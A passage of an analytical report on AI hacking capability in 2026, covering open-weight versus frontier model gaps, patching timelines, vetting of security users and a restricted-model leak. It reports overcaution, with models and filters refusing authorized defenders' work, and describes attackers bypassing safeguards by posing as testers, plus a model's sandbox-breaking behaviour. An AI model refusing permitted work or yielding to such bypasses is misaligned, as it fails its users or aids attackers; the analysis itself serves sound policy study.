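The sheet gives the number of runs because a percentage alone can mislead. Four failures in 200 runs is 2%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. A client with a fragile hospital network might accept 0.5% but not 5%.

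Publishing the addresses that Ferret attacks from is one of the debatable choices. It helps outsiders tell a stray test from a real intrusion. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index had published stable identifiers of this kind. But clients sometimes hire testers to find out whether their security staff would notice an intruder, and staff who recognized the addresses would know it was a test. The company could let testers use unlisted addresses for such jobs if the client's managers have them in advance.

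The revocation entry is also a compromise. Victims need to know that a stolen copy might keep working for a day after it is revoked, because otherwise they might stop watching the network too soon, but thieves can read the entry too. The company could publish "within a day" and give the exact interval between licence checks only to evaluators.

Readers of the public part have to trust that the restricted part exists and contains what the company claims. An outside evaluator could confirm this in a short public statement. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the restricted pages, a string of characters computed from their text that doesn't reveal their contents. Anyone who later obtained the pages, such as a court after an accident, could recompute the fingerprint and check whether the company had changed them.

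The whole sheet depends on the customer running Ferret as the company sold it. If the tester connects a different model, the test results no longer apply, and the permission checks may also work less well. If the company published the code, the entries for limits and logging would describe only unmodified copies, and the sheet would have to list revocation as "not possible".

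## How long a head start for defenders lasts

Being able to revoke an agent protects people only until attackers can download an equally good one elsewhere. Supporters of withholding strong models and supporters of publishing them disagree about how long that takes and whether defenders do anything useful in the meantime.

People who want to withhold a model have to show that open-weight models stay behind long enough for defenders to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed, and that defenders use the time to do so. A year's lead does not help a hospital whose suppliers fix nothing. People who want to publish can argue that the gap is too short to be useful, or that attackers who got the model on the first day would have done little extra damage. Showing that open models eventually catch up adds little to their case, since most people who favour a head start already accept that.

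### Measuring the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial equipment.

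Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Nobody defended either range, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

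OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so another developer of closed models had matched the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, combined several tests into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Open-weight models are a bigger threat to the head start than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI could filter and monitor its use.

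AISI published its first estimate of the gap between frontier and open-weight models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

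The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model trailed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, scoring 21.4% compared with 57.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. ExploitBench is the Chrome exploit test that OpenAI also ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it gives partial credit for weaker exploits.

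Moonshot's Kimi K3, which largely matched the leading American models in general ability in July, was much weaker at hacking. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together on a cyber range called The Last Ones and found that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the range once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 of them on average.

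Two stronger open models followed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to place it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges that were better defended than the old ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so an open model took about five months to match it.

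| Open-weight model | Who measured | Closed models it resembled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | AISI | Various | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | Closed frontier on a combined index | 6–7 months |
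| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | AISI | Mythos 5 on new ranges | About 5 months |

These estimates agree fairly well considering how different the tests are, but each has a weakness. Ten attempts on a range are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. On Doing Life, one of the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference could easily be luck. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underrated the open models, because it didn't try to adapt its setup to get the best out of them, as an attacker might.

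The testers switched off the closed models' filters, so the gap reflects what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Fable 5 with its filters on would have a much smaller advantage over an open model, or none.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind could reliably complete tasks roughly a third to half as long as the leading model could. The difference may have been larger this spring, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

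### Checking Anthropic's forecast

On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would reach Mythos's level in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It added that these rivals could release such models without safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic announced the models' arrival early, on September 29, less than four months after the forecast. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that "those models have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

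Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 is a little weaker than Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security lab Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading models did better. If Barry's gap of six to seven months runs from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 probably had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, but to a lesser degree.

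Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case, because AISI doesn't sell models and compared it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Kimi's weights came out seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after the forecast. AISI saw no refusals in its tests. Whether "many" companies had reached this level by December depends on how strictly one defines a Mythos-class model, but one open-weight model at that level is enough to end the head start for the systems it can break into. The first models therefore arrived slightly sooner than forecast, and the forecast was right about the lack of safeguards.

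Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. If so, the measured gap partly reflects that choice, and another developer could choose differently. Someone with the weights and enough computing power might also be able to retrain the model to recover some of that ability.

Low prices make the open models more useful to attackers than their success rates suggest. AISI spent about $85 on a full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was considerably weaker. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost for Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42 per successful run. At that price, a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hacked can accept seven failures in ten.

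### Finding Mythos's flaws with smaller models

Some critics argue that Mythos Preview never gave defenders much of a head start, because weaker models could already find the flaws that Anthropic used to show it off. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two attempts to show this. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, gave a range of models, including small ones, the relevant snippets of flawed code from Anthropic's public examples. In one example, all eight models he tried caught a memory flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The other attempt, by the company Vidoc Security, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent.

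Fort's test left out most of the work. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model recognizes the flaw whenever it sees it, but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound functions. It gets a perfect score if it is shown only the flawed function, but on the whole program it reports the flaw along with about 400 false alarms. At an hour each, checking them would take one person ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test on snippets also needs plenty of sound code. Some flaws are harder still to find because they arise from the way code in several files interacts, so no single snippet contains them. Anthropic also advertised Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws as well as find them.

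A good harness can do some of the searching by sending the model through the code piece by piece and making it recheck what it finds. According to SANS, which trains security staff, researchers put a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built harness and found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. This is better evidence against Mythos Preview's uniqueness than the snippets, because Chrome is enormous and nobody told the model where to look. But building the harness took skilled people, and Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may have been mostly that its users didn't need them.

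Attackers commonly get to see the relevant code when the maker of an open-source program publishes a fix, because anyone can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. Even a model that is only good at spotting flaws in snippets can then be quite dangerous. Defenders publish more of these hints as they fix more flaws.

### What defenders did with the time

By June, Glasswing's partners, about 50 organizations, had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months, an average of about 200 each. In its June announcement, Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck, but didn't say how many the software's makers had confirmed or patched. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, so the model was probably speeding up repairs too, though by less than it sped up discovery.

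OpenAI's work with GPT-5.6-Cyber shows the same imbalance on a smaller scale. By August, Google had issued a fix for the flaws found in Chrome, but OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and hundreds in an operating system's kernel.

Many flaws also remained for open models to find four months after Glasswing began. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. Glasswing's partners may already have reported some of these flaws, or may never have looked at those projects, so the figure doesn't measure how much they missed. But it does show that four months was far too short to clean up open-source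 software in general, and that defenders outside Glasswing can use an open model to look for flaws themselves.

A security fix protects users only once it reaches their machines, and the best evidence on this delay comes from browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix in Firefox's source code and sending it to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what an attacker could have known at the time and asked it to build an attack on the release then in use. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. An attacker could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing.

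Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a beginner couldn't have done this for $1,000 in September, although a criminal group could have spread the cost over many victims. The published fixes weren't enough to attack the most recent versions, for which the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched that flaw on October 27.

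The same method failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Both browsers now release updates every week, a sign that some defenders have used their time well. Weekly updates may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days.

Browsers are close to the best case for defenders because they mostly update themselves. A hospital may have to test a patch against its medical equipment before installing it, and a factory may wait for a planned shutdown. These organizations depend most on a long head start because they are the least able to patch quickly.

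### Whether an open Mythos would have been a disaster

In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, later argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. He expected "an acceleration" in attacks rather than a sudden change in the kind of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

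The comparison is flawed because Microsoft, Google and the other partners had already spent four months repairing the most widely used software when GLM-5.3 came out. If little happened afterwards, Lambert may have been right that the danger was exaggerated, or the repairs may have prevented the worst of it. Attackers also need time to adopt a new model, and a month gives them little. But the repairs were clearly incomplete, so attackers with GLM-5.3 still had many vulnerabilities to exploit. If they did little damage over a longer period, that would support Lambert's view.

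Lambert became less sure in late October, after a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, industry-wide change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that the Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, since the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

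A wave of disclosures is weak evidence for either side, because it can mean that defenders are finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them or that attackers are about to get a long list of targets. Counts of successful break-ins would be more useful, particularly if investigators recorded which model the attackers used and whether a patch already existed.

### Working out what is left

The value of a head start depends on how much longer it takes attackers to get a comparable model than it takes defenders to find and patch flaws and users to install the patches. If attackers get a comparable model after eight months, finding and patching takes three months, and installation takes four, there is one month to spare.

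An eight-month lag is generous for hacking ability in 2026. It is in the middle of AISI's range for 2025. It also matches CAISI's finding for DeepSeek V4, but that finding was about the model's overall ability (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The patching and installation times in the table below are assumptions, chosen to show how they affect the result. A negative number means that attackers get the model before defenders have finished.

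| Case | Gap | Find and patch | Install | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Open models catch up as fast as Kimi K3.1 Pro did | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Gap at the short end of AISI's estimate | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Eight-month gap, but volunteers take six months to patch | 8 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Eight-month gap, and users install within a month | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Five-month gap, and users install within a month | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
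| A browser patched in a month and updated within a week | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

The gap that AISI measured most recently is long enough for fast defenders but not for slow ones. A developer could try to lengthen it, for instance by making it harder for rivals to copy a model through its outputs, but can't control what other laboratories discover for themselves. Defenders have more control over the other two numbers. Cutting installation time from four months to one offsets the fall in the gap from eight months to five.

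A head start can still help when the result is negative, because some users install the patch before the last day. If a quarter of users in the second row's example install it in each of the four months after it comes out, half the machines will have it when attackers get the model at the end of month five. None would have had it if the developer had published the model on the first day. Even a head start of four months would protect a quarter of them. People who would withhold the model can therefore accept that the head start is too short for everyone to install the patch and still think it worth having.

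The subtraction also treats a month saved on patching as equal to a month saved on installation, which understates the risk of slow installation. In the same example, defenders publish the fix at the end of month three. Until month five, an attacker needs expertise or access to a restricted model to turn that fix into an exploit. After that, a downloaded model can do it in a day or two, and the half of users who haven't updated face attackers who know where the flaw is. A defender who speeds up patching without speeding up installation gives those attackers more published fixes to work from.

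The head start also began at different times for different defenders. The 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in June had missed the first two months. They had less than three months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out, and about five before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small company that never joined had no head start of its own and depended on its suppliers to find and fix flaws for it.

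The race continues after an open model catches up with Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic and OpenAI have better models, which can find flaws that the earlier ones missed, so a new head start has already begun. If open models stay about five months behind, a software maker that needs seven months to find and patch flaws and distribute the fixes will fall behind again with each new generation of models.

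## Whether vetting can tell defenders from attackers, and whom it shuts out

A software maker that keeps falling behind needs the newest models early. Unless a model developer or government has already chosen it for access, it has to convince a developer that it is a defender. The developer judges applicants mostly from documents, so it will sometimes approve an attacker and sometimes turn away a defender. Stricter checks let fewer attackers through but usually turn away more defenders.

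### Identity, profession and permission

A developer might want to know who an applicant is, whether they do security work, and whether they have permission to test a particular system. The usual evidence is much better for establishing the first two than the third.

| Evidence | Who they are | Whether they do security work | Whether they may test this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and a live selfie | Good evidence | None | None |
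| Security certificate | Some, if the examiner checked ID | Shows skill at the time of the exam | None |
| Credit for finding a flaw | Weak, since people can publish under a pseudonym | Shows skill, and that they reported at least one flaw | None for other systems |
| Signed statement | None | Only their word | Only their word |
| Contract with a client | Some | Shows recent work | Good evidence for the systems and dates it names, if the client is real |

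An identity check may be most useful after someone has misused an agent. The developer can ban the person as well as the account, and investigators have a name to start from. But a criminal could pay someone with a clean record to apply for access.

Certificates mainly show skill, which a competent criminal also has. Past credit for reporting a flaw is better evidence of good character, because the person could have sold or used the flaw instead. Such credit has probably become easier to earn, though, now that anyone can download a model that finds real flaws in open-source software.

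Permission is harder to check because it comes from the owner of the system and changes with every job. A tester with a perfect record can still attack a former client the day after the contract ends. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly take users' word that they have permission. They could check some cases. Companies with public bug bounties list the systems people may test, and a website's owner can prove control by posting a code on the site. Neither method helps much with a machine on a hospital's internal network. Some clients also wouldn't want an AI company to know they had hired testers.

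Sometimes permission to attack a system comes from a government rather than the system's owner. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a US presidential memorandum that directs officials to create a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under government control. A company in that programme would have government authority but not its targets' consent. A developer that required the owner's consent would have to refuse the company or make an exception.

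### The attackers who said they were testers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported attacks it had detected that September and blamed them on a China-linked group. According to Just Security's summary of the report, the group used Claude for a sophisticated espionage operation with little human input. Anthropic said the attackers had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

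The case shows that a stated purpose is very weak evidence by itself, because an attacker can easily type much the same thing as a real tester. A signed statement on an application is somewhat stronger evidence, because the developer can connect it to a person who might face consequences for lying. That threat is less likely to deter hackers whose own government protects them.

The case is limited evidence against vetting, because the attackers got past a model with false claims and nobody examined their documents. A state-backed group could probably have registered a company and hired people with certificates, but that would have taken months and left records, and the group would have had to start again after a ban. Vetting probably does more to stop criminals who have less money and patience.

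### Ten thousand applicants

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Approved | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The check approves 95% of honest applicants, yet about 85% of the people it rejects are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that someone is an attacker. If developers shared lists of the people they rejected, they would mostly be blacklisting defenders.

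A stricter check might stop 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 20% of the rest. Only one attacker would get in, but the developer would turn away 1,980 legitimate applicants. The stricter check would keep out nine more attackers than the looser one but reject 1,485 more legitimate applicants, or 165 for each additional attacker kept out.

That could still be worth it, depending on what one attacker can do. Ten dishonest customers among 9,415 could matter more here than in most businesses, because one account can run many agents. If each of the ten ran 20 agents at once, 200 agents would be looking for ways into other people's networks day and night. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 went after about 30 organizations.

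Two things limit the damage. An account running 20 agents against strangers produces a lot of activity for the developer to notice. The ten also gain only what the restricted model can do that the best open-weight model can't. In the UK AI Security Institute's latest comparison, the best open-weight model was about five months behind.

The table also assumes that everyone applies once, but OpenAI sometimes lets people try again when verification fails. If every malicious applicant tried three times, with a 10% chance each time, 27 would get in instead of 10. Second chances also help honest applicants whose first rejection was bad luck, such as a blurry photo. If all 495 rejections were like that, about 25 people would still be rejected after a second try. But someone rejected only for lacking a certificate will fail again.

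OpenAI doesn't tell people which check they failed, perhaps because an impostor could use the explanation to prepare a better application. But this also keeps honest applicants from learning about simple mistakes they could fix.

### How often the filters block defenders

People who haven't passed a check face filters and trained refusals that can't take their identity into account. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which came from authorized defenders.

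The models often refused to help with some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Claiming authorization seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have been more likely to mention it when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also rephrased requests to remove the claim. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest one possible explanation is that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

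That suspicion seems reasonable after the espionage campaign. But it penalizes students who tell the truth, and it could cause particular trouble for agents, whose standing instructions often describe them as authorized to do security work. An agent may fail at a refused step where a person could reword the request. The best argument for verification programmes is probably that they avoid this problem by attaching authorization to an account, so an attacker can't get it just by typing a claim.

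The study's refusal rates are dated, since it tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3). They may also be somewhat high, because it counted evasive or overly general answers as refusals. Still, Claude refused 19.5% of the requests and Llama only 6.6%. An attacker is free to choose Llama, but a defender's employer may not allow it.

Most of the newer figures concern Fable 5, for which Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad. Anthropic executive Dianne Penn told Axios at launch that they would send some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams aren't typical users, so the average understates the effect on them.

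Independent testers saw this in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from two model-testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and from Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks. In August, *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reported results from ordinary programming and system tasks, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 by default. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Its tasks don't require attacks either, but over 99% of the Claude refusals it recorded cited Anthropic's rules on cyber content.

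| Test | Model | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Fable 5 | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' general index | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
| Programming and system tasks, Davidovich and colleagues | Fable 5 | 12.9% of runs entirely; about another 15% apparently in part |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | About 35% of tasks |
| *GlobeBench* | Fable 5 | 80.2% of items |
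| *GlobeBench* | Fable 5.1 | 40.9% of items |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 | Nearly 100% |

The table shows that the share of work Fable 5 blocked depends greatly on the task. Some of the variation may also come from timing, because the filter that Anthropic added in July flagged more harmless code than before. None of these tests represents a defender's everyday work, so the table can't show what share of real defensive work Fable 5 blocked.

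A block also affects some users more than others. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request, but a program that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless its owner has set up a fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the filter doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score much more on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

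The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved repairing vulnerable code, which is clearly defensive work, and saw no refusals. However, it ran the model in Claude Code, which reroutes flagged requests instead of refusing them, so Opus 4.8 may have written some of the repairs.

Working defenders were less happy with Fable 5's restrictions. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Rob T. Lee of the training organization SANS found in early tests that the model routed routine incident response, detection and forensics to Opus 4.8. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that it wouldn't even read a blog post with some connection to security. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. Both comments appear in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов,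 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

Some of this was plainly a mistake even by Anthropic's own standards, because Anthropic counts incident response and secure coding as benign uses. It accepts such errors to keep a wide safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, thinks filtering hinders defenders too much. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that defenders code and debug every day, so a filter that disrupts this work slows them down while attackers carry on with other models. She compares this to the 1990s, when American export rules led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison is only partly fair, because weak encryption stayed in products for years, whereas Anthropic can retune a filter for everyone at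 once.

It has since done so. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a programming test because of its cyber filters. That is a smaller loss than the June complaints suggest. On *GlobeBench*, Fable 5.1 refused about half as often as Fable 5. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

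If Anthropic is right about that, many of the earlier blocks weren't protecting anyone. Better filters should keep reducing the kind of errors Suiche described, but they can't do much for penetration testers, whose requests look like attackers' requests because the work is the same.

### Who has trouble getting approved

Individuals face many small obstacles. Besides the identity check and the hardware key, OpenAI requires a paid plan, and it names two models of key that don't qualify. Anyone under 18 is ineligible, which rules out some talented bug hunters. People with employer-managed accounts can't turn on the security setting that individual access requires, so they have to use a personal account or persuade their employer to apply.

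People who pass the check can still lose access later. Some individuals lost access to Daybreak Blue because of a verification fault, which OpenAI called "our error" and apologized for. They had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI hasn't explained the fault, so it is unclear whether the process had approved people it should have rejected or had merely failed to check them properly. Either way, honest users lost a tool they may have been relying on.

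Volunteers who maintain open-source software can find it hard to show that they do security work, even if millions of people depend on their code. Many have no security certification or registered business. Some publish under a pseudonym and would rather not give an AI company their passport.

Data retention keeps out some people who could pass an identity check. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June because Anthropic would have kept copies of the test's secret questions. A penetration tester who has promised a client confidentiality faces a similar choice between using the model and keeping that promise.

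Defenders outside the United States may be denied access even with good credentials. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says it can't approve accounts where it is unavailable. People there can still use ChatGPT with its standard safeguards. The June directive against Anthropic was much broader and covered all foreigners. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse it. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) filled the gap with GLM-5.2.

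Shutting out foreign defenders can also hurt Americans. If a programmer in an unsupported country maintains a library that American hospitals use, its flaws stay in those hospitals' systems for longer. The programmer can use a Chinese open-weight model instead, but will then have roughly the same tools as attackers.

### Picking winners in the security industry

A rejected security company is also at a disadvantage against competitors that have access. Axios argues that success in the industry used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now depends on access to models as well. If one testing firm can use Mythos 5.2 and its rival can't, the first may find more flaws for the same fee and win the rival's clients. The rival's staff could be just as honest and skilled but lack the right paperwork.

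Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI sells Daybreak, so each decides whether some of its competitors get access to its best models. There doesn't seem to be public evidence that either has rejected a company to protect its own products. But a company that suspected this would have trouble proving it, particularly if the AI company didn't explain the rejection.

Competition between the AI companies gives honest firms some protection against being shut out. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or Google, or use an open-weight model that is a few months behind, and each developer loses revenue by rejecting honest customers. Competition helps less if all the developers ask for similar proof, because they would then all reject a firm without certificates or a public record.

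Developers have responded partly by giving defenders credits. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reported in September that OpenAI was offering defenders $1 billion in credits. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is giving $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Those credits are for patching live flaws, building processes that other projects can reuse, and finding ways to resist whole classes of attack.

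Credits help people who could pass the check but couldn't afford the model, but a maintainer who fails the check can't spend them on restricted access. Anthropic is also starting with a small number of large grants, so most volunteers will benefit only if a funded organization helps their project.

The individual tiers, Daybreak Blue and Defense Access, are more useful to someone working alone, since they cover much of what the students in the competition asked about. Freelance penetration testers still can't get the access their main work requires.

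Partner products reach the most people because their users don't have to qualify. Moussouris warned that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos, but a hospital can buy security software from one of Anthropic's partners without qualifying.

But somebody still has to choose the partners. A hospital will probably prefer a security product that includes Mythos 5 to a similar one without it, so this solution gives the AI companies more influence over which security firms succeed. A small vendor that isn't a partner could lose customers to one that is, even if its product used to be better.

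## Whether the controls hold once access is granted

Every security vendor that becomes a partner has employees, contractors and computers that the AI developer has never checked. Vetting mostly ends at approval, but problems can still arise afterwards. Outsiders have gained access through a supplier. Pirates have copied a product that its maker sold only to screened customers. AI companies have allegedly used fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them. Agents run by honest people have also attacked strangers.

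### The Mythos Preview leak

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the central claim hard to dismiss.

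Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, and had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond that supplier. It didn't confirm that anyone had used the model, or for how long.

The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group worked out the model's location partly from information hackers had taken from another company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the model for harmless tasks, not attacks.

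There was no known damage, but the group reportedly still had access when the story came out. Anthropic's monitoring of Glasswing looked for misuse, so someone doing harmless tasks would not have triggered an alarm. To catch this group, Anthropic or its supplier needed a simpler check of whether each person using the model was authorized to use it.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, concluded that if a random forum could get in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence for that, though a competent spy agency would have kept its access secret. His stronger argument is that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies, so a leak was bound to happen eventually.

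Anthropic now limits its most restricted tier to 25 people per organization. That helps, but 200 organizations with 25 users each would still have 5,000 users. The limit also covers only a customer's staff, and the person in this case reportedly worked for one of Anthropic's own contractors. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly what its investigation found. The obvious remedy is to hold suppliers to the rules that customers in the higher tiers must follow, such as using only devices the organization controls. The outsiders had only hosted access, so Anthropic could shut them out without recovering any files.

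### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

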